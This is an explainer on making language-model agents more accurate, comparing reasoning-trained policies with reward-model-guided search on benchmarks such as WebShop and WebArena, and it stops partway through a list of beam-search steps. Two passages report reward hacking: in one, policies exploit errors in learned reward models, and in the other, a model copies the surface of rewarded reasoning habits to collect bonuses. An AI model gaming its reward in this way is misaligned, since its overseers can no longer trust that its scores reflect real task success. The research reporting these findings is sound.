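# Training agents to reason before acting versus test-time search with reward models: accuracy and cost

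## What are the two approaches, and what do they have in common?

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model chooses a series of actions to carry out a task, such as buying a product on a website or fixing a software bug. At each step, the model reads what the surrounding software shows, including the result of its last command, and writes the next command. One bad early choice can spoil everything after it, so a lot of research aims to improve these choices.

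There are two broad ways to make an agent more accurate. Developers can train the model to write out its reasoning before each action. Alternatively, they can leave the model as it is, sample many candidate actions or whole attempts from it, and use a reward model (a second model, trained to score candidates) to choose among them. Both approaches take extra computation, and both have raised scores on standard tests. It is hard to say which improves accuracy more, because few experiments compare them directly and most of those use small models.

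### One purchase in five actions

Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *WebShop*, built a simulated online store with 1.18 million products copied from amazon.com, where an agent receives a written request and has to buy something that fits it. One request is for a sixteen-pack of apple cinnamon freeze-dried banana chips at under 50 dollars. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, printed a run in which the agent got this right with five actions:

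1. It searched for the product by name.
2. It clicked on a packet of banana crisps in the results.
3. It chose the flavour "apple cinnamon".
4. It chose the size "pack of 16".
5. It clicked "Buy Now".

After each action the store returned a new page, which is the observation. The agent loop alternates between observations and actions until the task ends. The model may also reason in writing before acting, which has no effect on the store. In Yao and colleagues' ReAct scheme, this reasoning counts as an extra kind of action that changes only the context, the text the model reads before its next choice.

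The language model that produces the actions is the policy. One complete attempt at a task, with all its observations, reasoning and actions, is a trajectory. Researchers usually describe the whole arrangement as a partially observable Markov decision process: each action moves the environment from one state to the next, a reward measures success, and the agent sees only part of the state. (WebShop, for instance, hides the list of product attributes that its scoring program uses.) Xi, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *AgentPRM*, write the probability of a trajectory as a product over its actions, which with the steps numbered from 1 comes to:

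π(τ | s₁) = π(a₁ | s₁) × π(a₂ | s₂) × … × π(aₙ | sₙ)

Here π is the policy, τ is the trajectory, aₜ is the action at step t, and sₜ is the record of everything up to that point, including the request. Single steps matter so much because their probabilities are multiplied. If an agent made each of five choices correctly 90% of the time and could not undo a mistake, it would get the purchase right only 59% of the time. Real tasks are a bit easier than that, since a web agent that opens the wrong page can often go back.

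When the agent buys something, WebShop computes a reward between 0 and 1. The reward is roughly the share of the requested attributes, options and price limit that the product meets, reduced if the product is the wrong type. The five-action run scored 1.0. Yao and colleagues also show a run from the same language model without reasoning text, which scored 0.125.

### Where the extra computation goes

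Both runs began with the same search and got the same page of results, but their second actions differed. Without reasoning, the agent clicked the first product on the list, a 100-pack of strawberry banana crisps for 85 dollars, and bought it without choosing any options. With reasoning, the model used extra computation to write a few sentences comparing the three listed products before this one action. It judged that the first was the wrong flavour, the second was not banana chips, and the third was banana crisps and worth checking. It clicked the third, but the product page offered apple cinnamon.

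This is a single example, which the researchers picked to make a point. Written reasoning influences the model's next action but doesn't fully determine it. Here, before choosing the size, the model wrote that the "pack of 6" seemed good to buy, but oddly, it then clicked the pack of 16.

On the same page, search with a reward model would instead use its computation to generate more candidates and score them. Suppose the policy writes no reasoning. In step-level best-of-N, the software samples eight candidate clicks from the policy, perhaps five for the strawberry crisps and three for the plain banana crisps. The reward model reads the request and the page and scores each click, and the agent carries out the one with the highest score. In plain best-of-N, the agent makes the whole purchase eight times in separate copies of the store, and the reward model picks one of the eight finished trajectories.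 Beam search lies between these two methods. It keeps a few unfinished purchases, extends each in several ways, and drops the low-scoring ones as it goes.

*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) divides reward models into two kinds by what they score. An outcome reward model scores a finished trajectory, such as the completed purchase, and a process reward model scores single steps or unfinished trajectories, such as the click on the banana crisps.

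The meaning of a step's score should depend on the task. A step in mathematics is either correct or incorrect, but Xi and colleagues point out that agent actions have no such clear-cut correctness. Their example is an agent that must leave a page to log in before it can post a comment. The login click leads away from the target, but the task fails without it. They therefore train their model to predict how likely the task is to succeed after an action and how much that likelihood changed from one step to the next.

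"Verifier" is the broader term for anything that judges candidates. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (V, Rathee and Anand, 2025) includes trained reward models, hand-written rules, and language models simply prompted to act as judges. A set of software tests is also a verifier.

Two metrics separate the quality of the candidate attempts from the quality of the verifier that chooses among them. Pass@k is the share of tasks on which at least one of k attempts succeeds, which is the highest score any selector can reach. Best@k is the share of tasks solved by the attempt the verifier picks out of k. If an agent makes five attempts at each of 100 tasks, at least one attempt succeeds on 70 tasks, and the verifier picks a successful one on 55, then pass@5 is 70% and best@5 is 55%. The 15-point difference is the verification gap.

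A model can generate good programs that a selector then fails to choose. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports an example from the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, which allows 50 submissions per problem. A version of the company's reasoning model o1 generated many more programs than that, so the system had to choose which to submit. Choosing at random would have earned 156 points on average, while choosing with the help of tests and a learned scoring function earned 213. With the limit raised to 10,000 submissions and no selection, the same model earned 362 points, which was above the gold medal threshold.

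### The two overlap

The two approaches overlap, because most agents in search experiments also write out their reasoning. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (Choudhury, 2025) defines an action as a string of text that holds both the reasoning and the command, so its reward model compares candidates that each include their own reasoning. The ReAct format from 2022 is still in use. The official agent that comes with Terminal-Bench, a current benchmark, runs a ReAct-style loop, according to *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026).

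Both approaches also use rewards. Reinforcement learning, the training method behind most recent reasoning models, raises the probability of whatever led to reward. That reward can come from a fixed rule, such as a check of the final answer, or from a reward model. Choudhury uses the same reward model to train the policy and, later, to choose among its candidate actions. The approaches differ in when the rule or model is applied. In the first, it is used only during training, so the agent must later choose actions on its own, while search uses it to rank candidates as the agent works.

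Long reasoning can include a form of search. *o1 a technical primer*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, describes o1 as a model that learned to search implicitly within its chain of thought, without an explicit search algorithm. The survey by V and colleagues classifies long reasoning and verifier-guided sampling as test-time scaling because both use more computation while solving the task.

Training improves the policy's own choice of action, while test-time search improves the selection among actions the policy proposes. In the banana-chip purchase, a selector can't choose the right click if it isn't among the eight candidates. Training can make the right click more likely, but a trained agent that acts on its first choice has no further check to catch its remaining mistakes.

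### How the two lines of work developed

Both approaches began with written math problems, where answers are easy to check. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) collected 8,500 school-level problems, sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, labelled every solution by its final answer, and trained a verifier on those labels. At test time the verifier picked one of 100 new solutions, which improved accuracy about as much as using a model 30 times larger. The paper also has early evidence that reasoning helps. When the researchers trained a smaller model to give the answer directly, without intermediate steps, its accuracy fell from 20.6% to 5.2%. Training the solution-writing model for longer kept improving its single best guess, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 100 guesses went down because its solutions had become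 too alike. Longer training can therefore reduce the variety that a verifier needs to choose from.

ReAct extended written reasoning to agents a year later. Yao and colleagues prompted a fixed language model with one or two worked examples per task that included written thoughts. On WebShop the success rate was 40.0%, against 30.1% for the same prompt without thoughts. In ALFWorld, a text game set in a household, the best runs reached 71% with thoughts and 45% without. It is disputed whether the reasoning itself caused these gains. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes the ALFWorld gains to the close resemblance between the worked examples and the test tasks, and reports that trivial changes to the examples, such as swapping in synonyms, hurt performance. This is a serious objection to prompting models to reason, but it applies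 less to training them to. Yao and colleagues' own results suggest that training works differently. On a question-answering task, ReAct was the worst of four prompting methods for their smaller models, but it became the best of the four after the models were trained on 3,000 successful ReAct trajectories.

Meanwhile, work on verifiers moved from judging whole solutions to judging single steps. For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), human labellers judged 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to mathematics problems. The process reward model trained on these labels solved 78.2% of 500 harder problems by choosing among many sampled solutions, clearly beating an outcome reward model. The two models' training data differed a lot, so the researchers repeated the comparison at small scale with identical solutions, and the process reward model still did better. They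 deliberately did not train the model that wrote the solutions against the reward model, so the method relied almost entirely on selection.

The reasoning models that followed focused on improving the policy, the model that generates the answers. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1 to reason productively in a long chain of thought, and found that accuracy rose with more training and with more thinking time. On the 2024 AIME, a hard American school mathematics exam, OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems, while o1 solved 74% with one sample per problem. Selecting among many samples still helped, and OpenAI reports that o1 reached 93% when a learned scoring function ranked 1,000 samples per problem.

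*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, described a recipe of this kind in detail. Its first model, R1-Zero, learned from fixed rules that rewarded correct answers and the right format, and its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. DeepSeek did not use learned reward models when training on reasoning tasks because it had seen policies exploit errors in such models, known as reward hacking. These results are all in mathematics, though, where the model answers without acting on an environment. An agent has to deal with the effects of its actions, and it is an open question how much of either success carries over.

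### The benchmarks that recur

Most of the agent evidence comes from five sets of tasks.

- WebShop is the simulated store described above. Its "score" is the average reward and its "success rate" is the share of purchases with a full reward of 1. The two can differ widely: the ReAct agent had a score of 66.6 out of 100 and a success rate of 40.0%.
- ALFWorld is a text game in which the agent finds, cleans, heats or moves objects around a simulated house. It has six types of task, and researchers usually test on 134 games held back from training.
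- WebArena has 812 tasks on working copies of a shop, a forum, a code-hosting site and a content management system. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *WebArena*, grade what the agent achieved and ignore the route it took. People managed 78.24% and the best agent of 2023 only 14.41%. Many later papers use WebArena-Lite, which *WebATLAS* (2025) describes as a quality-controlled subset of 165 tasks.
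- SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real bug reports and requests from open-source Python projects. The agent edits the code, and software tests decide whether the edit works.
- Terminal-Bench has 89 tasks at a computer's command line, among them compiling code, training models and fixing broken systems. As *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) explains, each comes with an isolated environment, a set of tests and a reference solution.

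The official grade is available only after the attempt has ended, and a fair selector may not use it. If it could, best@k would equal pass@k.

Several of these sets are so small that a three-point lead on them may well be luck. *Occamy-1.0* (2026), for example, reports Terminal-Bench scores from one attempt at each of the 89 tasks, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about five percentage points. For the same score, the standard error is about four points on the 134 ALFWorld games or the 165 WebArena-Lite tasks, and about two on the 500 requests that most WebShop papers test on.

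## How is an agent trained to reason before it acts?

Training usually begins with imitation, in which the agent learns to reproduce example trajectories that include some reasoning before each action. It then attempts tasks on its own and learns from the results by reinforcement learning. *WEBAGENT-R1* (Wei, Yao and colleagues, 2025) trained two small language models this way on the WebArena websites. It also tested versions without the imitation stage and versions with much longer reasoning, which gives some idea of what each part contributes.

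### Learning from examples

The examples were 9,460 public trajectories, recorded by running a hand-written solver for each type of task on the websites. Each step pairs an action with a short remark, and the policy learns to write this kind of remark as its reasoning. This reasoning is very thin. For example, when the finished agent looked up the three best-selling products of January 2023, its entire thought before the first click was "Element: the 'REPORTS' section on the left sidebar".

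Supervised fine-tuning minimises this loss:

L = −average of log π(aₜ | hₜ)

Here hₜ is the history up to and including the current page, and aₜ is the next action in the example. The loss falls as the policy gives that action a higher probability, from 0.69 at a probability of 0.5 to 0.11 at 0.9. Training on this loss teaches the policy which commands exist and where things are on each site. It gives little practice in recovering from mistakes, though, because a script that solves the task rarely lands on the wrong page.

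### One reward for a whole attempt

Wei and colleagues then train the agent on 647 tasks. For each task, the agent makes several attempts in separate browsers, all starting from the same page. When an attempt ends, WebArena's fixed checks, rather than a reward model, score it 1 or 0. Depending on the task, these checks compare the agent's answer with the expected text, inspect the final web address, or run a script to see whether the page changed as requested.

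The update compares the attempts at one task with each other, which is why the method is called group relative policy optimization. Attempt i, with reward rᵢ, gets an "advantage" that measures how much better it did than its group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Suppose an agent tries the banana-chip purchase four times and only the first attempt succeeds, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. The advantages are then:

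- successful attempt: (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ +1.73
- each failed attempt: (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58

(Software that divides by n − 1 when computing the standard deviation gives +1.5 and −0.5 instead.) Training makes the text of the successful attempt more likely and the text of the three failures less likely. The effect of a success is stronger when successes are rare. If two of the four attempts succeed, each success gets only +1. If all four fail or all four succeed, every reward equals the mean and the policy learns nothing from that task.

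An agent's attempt consists of many actions, and each action consists of many tokens, the words and pieces of words that a language model produces one at a time. Wei and colleagues spread the advantage over all of them. Their training maximises

J = (1/G) Σᵢ (1/|τᵢ|) Σⱼ (1/|aᵢⱼ|) Σₜ [ min(ρ·Aᵢ, clip(ρ, 1−ε, 1+ε)·Aᵢ) − β·KL ]

where G is the number of attempts, |τᵢ| is the number of actions in attempt i, and |aᵢⱼ| is the number of tokens in its j-th action. The ratio ρ compares a token's probability under the updated policy with its probability when the agent made the attempt. With ε at 0.2, a token in a successful attempt gets no further push once its probability has risen by 20%, which keeps any single update small. The KL term is a slight penalty for drifting away from a reference version of the policy. Because of the averaging, a long attempt counts no more than a short one.

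This takes a lot of computation because a single web page can run to thousands of tokens. The software therefore replaces earlier pages with a short placeholder but keeps the full list of past actions. The loss covers only the text the agent generated.

The formula doesn't measure whether the reasoning is good. Jin, Paladugu and Xiong (2025), in *Beneficial Reasoning Behaviors in Agentic Search and Effective Post-Training to Obtain Them*, trained search agents with the same kind of update. Each step's output consists of reasoning and an action, and both get the advantage of the whole attempt. In the WebShop run described earlier, the model wrote that the "pack of 6" seemed good to buy and then clicked the pack of 16. If that run were the one success out of four, training would reinforce the mistaken remark along with the careful comparison that led to the right product. Any sensible reasoning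 in the three failures would become less likely. These errors even out only over many attempts, and only if good reasoning comes before success more often than before failure.

### What each stage added

Wei and colleagues tested their agents on the 165 tasks of WebArena-Lite.

| Policy | Prompting only | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 6.1% | 20.0% | 33.9% |
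| Qwen2.5-3B, long reasoning in the examples | 6.1% | 24.5% | 30.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, no imitation stage | 6.1% | – | slightly below 6.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.5% | 20.6% | 44.8% |

For the standard Qwen agent, reinforcement learning added 13.9 points, or 23 more tasks, which is unlikely to be luck.

The method probably contributed less than Llama's rise from 20.6% to 44.8% suggests. Wei and colleagues started that run from a model released by an earlier project, WebRL, which had already trained it on extra data generated with GPT-4. WebRL's agent scores 42.4% on the same test. If the released model is that agent, which Wei and colleagues don't say, their reinforcement learning added only 2.4 points, or four tasks. The final 44.8% is still impressive for a model with 8 billion parameters. OpenAI's much stronger o3 scored 39.4%, but Wei and colleagues only prompted o3, whereas they trained their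 own agent on the same websites.

Llama reached just 23.0% with filtered imitation, which trains only on successful trajectories. Copying successes therefore isn't enough, at least with this model and data.

The run without imitation failed because the untrained model kept producing incomplete commands, such as a click with no target, and so almost never earned a reward. The update formula makes this worse. With a 6.1% chance of success on every task, four attempts would all fail 78% of the time, leaving nothing to learn from. At 20% that falls to 41%. (In reality the successes bunch up on the easy tasks, so even more groups would be useless.)

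Imitation isn't always necessary. Jin and colleagues applied reinforcement learning directly to Qwen3-1.7B, a small model that already writes out its reasoning. Its average score on three web-search benchmarks rose from 7.7% to 13.9%, and it learned the required command format within 20 training steps. Whether a model can skip imitation probably depends on whether it succeeds often enough at the start for reinforcement learning to improve it.

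To make the long-reasoning examples, Wei and colleagues gave another model, QwQ-32B, the task, the page and the action that the script had taken, and asked it to explain the decision in the first person. Agents that imitated these explanations did better before reinforcement learning (24.5% against 20.0%) and worse afterwards (30.3% against 33.9%). Wei and colleagues suspect that the fixed reasoning patterns left the policy less room to explore. They may be right, but each gap is only six or seven tasks, about what chance alone could produce. The result is weak evidence against long reasoning, particularly since QwQ-32B was explaining actions it had been given, not working out which action to take.

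### How much of the gain comes from reasoning?

Wei and colleagues also tested the effect of reasoning without any training. They prompted three models with and without an instruction to think before each action.

| Model | Success rate | Tokens per turn | Number of turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 15.9% → 36.9% | 56 → 57 | 5 → 10 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.8% → 8.5% | 43 → 39 | 7 → 11 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3.2% → 6.1% | 139 → 142 | 6 → 17 |

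The thinking format more than doubled o4-mini's success rate. The model wrote no more per turn but took twice as many turns, which is strange if the benefit comes from working things out in writing. However, o4-mini is a reasoning model that also thinks before it writes its visible output. OpenAI's interface hides that thinking, so the 57 tokens presumably exclude it. The test therefore compares two prompts and doesn't measure how o4-mini would do with no reasoning at all.

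Wei and colleagues found that raising the limit on turns improved prompted agents, imitation-trained agents and agents trained with reinforcement learning. Acting for longer therefore helps, and the format may work by stopping agents from giving up early. But attempts can also be longer because the agent avoided an early mistake. Nor can longer attempts explain the whole gain from reinforcement learning, because the number of turns rose at the start of training, then fell and levelled off, while the reward began to climb again towards the end.

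Familiarity with the websites probably explains more of the improvement than better general reasoning does. Training and testing used the same five sites. Imitation brought a 3-billion-parameter model and an 8-billion-parameter model to almost the same score, about 20%. Wei and colleagues conclude that off-the-shelf models mostly lacked knowledge of page structure and web-specific behaviour. The gains from reinforcement learning were also uneven. Qwen went from 16.7% to 53.3% on the code-hosting site, stayed at 26.9% on the map site and dropped from 42.1% to 26.3% on the forum. The forum drop amounts to only about three tasks, but better general reasoning should have helped more evenly across the sites.

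Wei and colleagues do not report running the same training without any written reasoning, which would be the obvious way to test how much the reasoning contributes. Their best agent writes so little before each click that it would be surprising if the writing accounted for most of the improvement.

### Good habits or right answers?

Jin and colleagues looked at which kinds of reasoning are worth imitating in the first place. Their agents answer difficult questions by searching the web. They took 500 questions that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had answered correctly and the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B had got wrong, and had a language model compare each pair of trajectories. Four habits stood out in the successful ones:

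- checking information against several sources
- judging how trustworthy a source is
- changing the search strategy in response to the results
- noticing and fixing earlier mistakes

They then trained copies of Qwen3-1.7B on different 20,000-step selections of Gemini's trajectories and put every copy through the same reinforcement learning. The scores below are averages over three web benchmarks.

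| Examples for imitation | Correct answers in the examples | Steps per example | Score after imitation | Score after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 7.7 | 13.9 |
| Random selection | 40.0% | 4.6 | 12.5 | 18.4 |
| Correct answers only | 100% | 3.9 | 12.6 | 20.0 |
| All four habits | 49.8% | 6.8 | 11.8 | 22.3 |
| All four habits, correct answers only | 100% | 5.9 | 11.3 | 23.6 |
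| All four habits, wrong answers only | 0% | 7.6 | 9.3 | 23.5 |

Surprisingly, the last two rows show that a model that had imitated only failures ended up performing as well as one that had imitated only successes, as long as the examples showed all four habits. Jin and colleagues conclude that reasoning behaviour matters more than correct answers at this stage. Reinforcement learning can apparently teach the policy to answer correctly later, if the policy has learned to explore. After training on the four habits, the policy took more steps, solved more questions at least once in eight attempts, and kept more variety in its outputs during reinforcement learning.

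The steps column suggests another explanation. Trajectories that show all four habits are much longer than those chosen for correct answers, so the model may mainly have learned to keep searching. Jin and colleagues didn't compare the habits with equally long trajectories that lacked them. The advantage was about the same size on their other model, Llama-3.2-3B, where training on the habits gave 19.9 and training on correct answers gave 17.4. (They print 13.3 for the latter, but the three benchmark scores they list average 17.4.)

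In their experiments, when Qwen3-1.7B went straight into reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer, its scores rose but most of its good reasoning habits became rarer. The share of trajectories in which it noticed and fixed a mistake fell from 39.7% to 11.2%.

Jin and colleagues then rewarded the habits directly, adding 0.1 to the reward for each one that appeared in a trajectory. The share of trajectories with error recovery rose to 86.5%, but the model scored only 7.8% on GAIA, a benchmark of questions for general assistants, compared with 16.3% under the ordinary reward (11.7% in their main results). They call this reward hacking, meaning that the model earned the bonus by imitating the surface of the habits. The same could happen in other attempts to fix the blind spot in the update formula by scoring the reasoning text.

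### Reasoning between tool calls in current models

Frontier agents now reason at far greater length than WebAgent-R1's one-line remarks. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), a technical report on models from the Chinese company MiniMax, describes the usual pattern, called interleaved thinking:

τ = (reasoning₁, action₁, observation₁, reasoning₂, action₂, observation₂, …)

An action here is typically a tool call, such as running code or searching the web. After each action, the software adds the model's complete output, including its reasoning, to the history, so the model can build on its earlier plans and conclusions. If the software kept only the actions and their results, the model would have to work out again why it had taken each action. A model that did all its reasoning before the first action couldn't react to what the tools return.

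MiniMax also rewards the agent at each step during training, rather than only once at the end. The reward combines task performance, feedback on the agent's behaviour and a bonus for speed, and each action gets credit only for rewards from its own step onwards.

Anthropic and OpenAI describe similar behaviour in their developer documentation. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, reasoning between tool calls is automatic on every Claude model that supports "adaptive" thinking, where the model decides when and how deeply to reason. Developers can't turn thinking off on Claude Fable 5.2 or Claude Opus 5.5. When a tool returns a result, their software must send it back with the earlier reasoning unaltered. Developers see at most a summary of the reasoning, because the full text is encrypted. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* says the encryption is meant to stop people from using Claude's reasoning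 to train other models.

OpenAI likewise tells developers to return a model's reasoning along with the tool results. Before GPT-5.6, OpenAI's models by default lost their reasoning when the user sent a new message. GPT-5.6 keeps it, and *Builders guide to GPT-5.6* states that OpenAI trained the model this way end to end. GPT-6.2 Astra rejects requests to set its reasoning effort to "none".

Keeping earlier reasoning can reduce how much an agent needs to reason before each action. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reports that when GPT-5.6 Sol kept its reasoning while playing the benchmark's unfamiliar games, it reasoned less before acting because it didn't have to work out the game again at each step. It also got better at learning as it played. This change alone may not explain the tripled score, since OpenAI also changed how the system shortens a long history. Anthropic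 similarly warns that dropping earlier reasoning can significantly increase the number of tokens a model produces.

MiniMax (2025) tested its M2 model with the earlier reasoning either kept or deleted before each new step. Keeping it raised the score from 64 to 87 on τ²-bench, a test of tool use in conversations with a simulated customer, from 31.4 to 44.0 on BrowseComp, which asks for facts that are hard to find on the web, and from 67.9 to 75.7 on GAIA. The gain on SWE-bench Verified was only 2.2 points, from 67.2 to 69.4, which could be chance. However, the 2026 report lists software engineering among the areas with particularly large improvements, without giving numbers. *DeepTool* (2026) also found that keeping the reasoning helped on all seven of its benchmarks.

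Old reasoning may not help every model. MiniMax designed M2 to work with its earlier reasoning in view, so deleting it removes context the model was built to use. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?*, got the opposite result with DeepSeek V4 Flash. On 80 office, coding, web and security tasks, deleting all past reasoning raised the average reward from 0.627 to 0.718 and cut token use by 63%.

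Most of that improvement came from the security tasks, where the score rose by 23 points, while the coding score barely changed. Even deleting a random 5% of the reasoning raised the security score by 20 points, which suggests that the unmodified agent had an unusual problem with those tasks. When Wang and colleagues deleted reasoning more selectively on the full set of 260 tasks, the security score again rose by 23 points, but the scores for coding, office and web tasks fell.

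Their smaller controlled tests are more informative. In one, deleting all earlier reasoning lowered the score from 0.872 to 0.675, but keeping just the most recent piece prevented any drop. In another, clearing the agent's reasoning made no difference once it had written the relevant code to disk. So past reasoning seems to matter as long as it holds something the agent hasn't yet recorded elsewhere. That would fit MiniMax's numbers quite well, because in software work much of the agent's thinking ends up in the files. *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* (2026), by contrast, kept earlier reasoning in four kinds of dialogue task, and average results fell in three.

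All these comparisons remove only older reasoning, and the model still reasons afresh before each action. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) comes closer to removing the reasoning itself, by taking away the scratchpad in which one agent writes its thoughts while solving visual puzzles. The share of puzzles solved within two tries fell from 57.5% to 51.75%, and the cost fell by 32%. Even without the scratchpad, the agent solved far more puzzles than the benchmark's baseline, a single model call with written reasoning, which solved 30%. Most of the agent's advantage came from other parts of the system, such as dividing up the work and running code to check answers. Outside researchers can't run a full version of this test on Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, because they can't turn off reasoning in either model.

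## How does search with a reward model choose actions?

Researchers have to decide what the score of a single action should mean before they can train a reward model to guide an agent's search.

### What the score means

Most process reward models for agents predict the value of an action, which is the final reward the agent can expect after taking it:

Q(s, a) = the average final reward if the agent takes action a in state s and the policy then finishes the task

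Suppose the agent clicks on the plain banana crisps in the banana-chip purchase, and the policy then finishes the purchase ten times from that page. Six of the purchases earn the full reward of 1, two earn 0.5 and two earn nothing. The estimated value of the click is the average reward, (6 × 1 + 2 × 0.5) / 10 = 0.7.

The value of a click depends on the policy as well as on the click itself. If the policy never chooses a pack size, even the right product page has a low value. The scores of a reward model trained on one policy's attempts therefore reflect some of that policy's weaknesses.

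The reward model is usually a language model with an extra numeric output. Training reduces the squared difference between this output and a label. Getting the labels is the hard part because most environments give a reward only at the end of an attempt.

### Three ways to label a step

One way to estimate an action's value is to return to the state after the action, let the policy finish the task several times, and average the results, as in the example. Each continuation is called a rollout. Xiong, Song and colleagues (2024) used five rollouts per step in *Watch Every Step! LLM Agent Learning via Iterative Step-Level Process Refinement*. This makes the labels quite noisy. If an action leads to success exactly half the time, five pass-or-fail rollouts will put its value at 0.2 or below, or 0.8 or above, 38% of the time.

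Xiong and colleagues checked their WebShop labels against a hand-written scoring rule. For pairs of actions from the same state with clearly different estimated values, the labels and the rule agreed on the order at most 82% of the time. They mainly used the labels to train a policy, but they also trained a reward model on 70,000 labelled actions to replace the rollouts. Across three base models, the reward model achieved between 38% and 76% of the improvement that the rollouts had brought, so some information is lost when a model has to predict the labels.

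Xia, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *AgentRM*, arranged the rollouts in a search tree, which concentrates them on the more promising parts of a task. The root of the tree is the start of the task and every branch is an action. They first trained the policy on some expert trajectories so that it would succeed reasonably often, and then repeated four stages:

1. Selection: walk down from the root to a state that the search has not yet expanded. At each fork, take the branch with the highest V + c × √(log Nₚ / (1 + N)). Here V is the branch's current value, N is its number of visits, Nₚ is the number of visits to its parent, and c is a constant. The first term favours actions that have gone well, and the second favours actions that the search has rarely tried.
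2. Expansion: sample several next actions from the policy and merge identical ones.
3. Simulation: finish the task several times from each new state and average the final rewards.
4. Backpropagation: go back up to the root and average the new values into every state on the way.

If a state has a value of 0.5 after four visits, and its two new branches get values of 1 and 0.8, its value becomes (0.5 × 4 + 1 + 0.8) / 6 ≈ 0.63.

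Xia and colleagues built such trees for WebShop, ALFWorld and SciWorld, a text game about science experiments. They discarded states with too few visits to give reliable averages and trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on the rest. The search visits bad actions less often, so this filter may remove many of the examples that would teach the model to recognise them.

Both methods have to restart from the middle of an attempt, which isn't always practical. *ARBOR* (2026) points out that for agents that search the web, this means rolling back to earlier states and paying for more calls to the search service. Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, add that actions such as sending an email or deleting a file can't be reversed at all. (Their own method scores actions without training a reward model.)

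Xi and colleagues avoid restarts in AgentPRM. They sample 16 complete attempts per task and build the labels from changes in the reward model's own predictions, an approach called temporal-difference estimation. Leaving out a discount factor, the label for step t is:

Q̂ₜ = Mₜ + λ(Mₜ₊₁ − Mₜ) + λ²(Mₜ₊₂ − Mₜ₊₁) + …

Mₜ is the model's current prediction for the action at step t, and λ is 0.95. At the last step, the actual reward replaces the prediction.

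Take a successful attempt of three steps, where the model currently predicts 0.4 for the first action and 0.5 for the second. The labels are:

- third action: 1, the actual reward
- second action: 0.5 + 0.95 × (1 − 0.5) ≈ 0.98
- first action: 0.4 + 0.95 × (0.5 − 0.4) + 0.95² × (1 − 0.5) ≈ 0.95

If the attempt had failed, the labels would have been 0, 0.03 and 0.04. So in a short task, each label is close to the result of its attempt. The model learns to predict values in between by training on many attempts. If similar clicks appear in some successes and some failures, its best prediction is between the two results.

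Xi and colleagues report that labelling by rollouts took 1.9 times as many tokens on WebShop and 2.8 times as many on BabyAI, a grid-world game, and produced slightly worse reward models. But their rollout labels were unusually crude, because an action got a label of 1 if any of its 16 rollouts succeeded. An action whose rollouts succeed only 10% of the time would get a 1 about 81% of the time. Averaging the rollouts, as Xiong and colleagues did, would have made the comparison fairer.

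### Promise and progress

AgentPRM's training loss has two parts:

L = L_Q + β × L_A

L_Q = average of ½ (Mₜ − Q̂ₜ)²

L_A = average of ½ [(Mₜ − Mₜ₋₁) − (Q̂ₜ − Q̂ₜ₋₁)]²

The weight β is 1. L_Q penalises errors in estimating promise, which is Xi and colleagues' term for how likely the task is to succeed after an action. L_A penalises errors in estimating progress, their term for how much that likelihood changed since the previous action.

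Reinforcement learning usually measures progress by the advantage, which is the value of an action minus the value of the state in which the agent took it. If the environment always responds to an action in the same way and gives no reward before the end, the value of the current state equals the value of the previous action, so subtracting the previous action's score from the current action's score gives the advantage.

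In Xi and colleagues' example, an agent has to log in before it can comment. Suppose the label is 0.3 for the action before the login click and 0.6 for the click itself. One reward model predicts 0.4 and 0.5, and another predicts 0.4 and 0.7. Both are wrong by 0.1 on each action, so L_Q is the same for both. But the first model predicts a rise of only 0.1 where the labels rise by 0.3, so its L_A is ½ × 0.2² = 0.02. The second model predicts the correct rise, so its L_A is zero. During search, the first model might rank the login click below a useless action that stays on the right page, such as typing a comment while logged out.

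Xi and colleagues use the example to argue that promise alone is not enough. But a perfect estimate of promise would already favour the login click, because promise depends on the final reward, not on how close the agent is to the target page. A better reason for the second term is that learned estimates are never perfect, and training on the differences helps the model rank neighbouring actions correctly. The second term affects only training, since the search still ranks candidates by the single score M.

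L_A seems to help. When Xi and colleagues removed it, results fell under every sampling method they tried. It may also explain most of AgentPRM's lead on WebShop over one of their baselines, which gives every step the reward of its whole attempt. AgentPRM's labels aren't very different from that baseline's on WebShop, where they allow at most six rounds.

### From scores to actions

Best-of-N uses the reward model only to choose among N finished trajectories. With a process reward model, the software has to combine the step scores into one score for each trajectory. Xi and colleagues use the score of the last step. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026), a paper on data-analysis agents, names the sum and the mean as the typical choices. A sum can favour needlessly long attempts, since ten steps that score 0.5 each beat five steps that score 0.9 each.

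Step-level best-of-N uses the reward model at each step to choose among N candidate actions. If the reward model can score an action before the agent carries it out, this needs only one copy of the environment. But the agent commits to each choice immediately, so it can recover from a bad one only if the environment provides a way to undo it.

Beam search delays the commitment by keeping several unfinished attempts. With a beam width of W₁ and an expansion width of W₂, Xia and colleagues run it like this:

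1. Sample W₁ × W₂ first actions.
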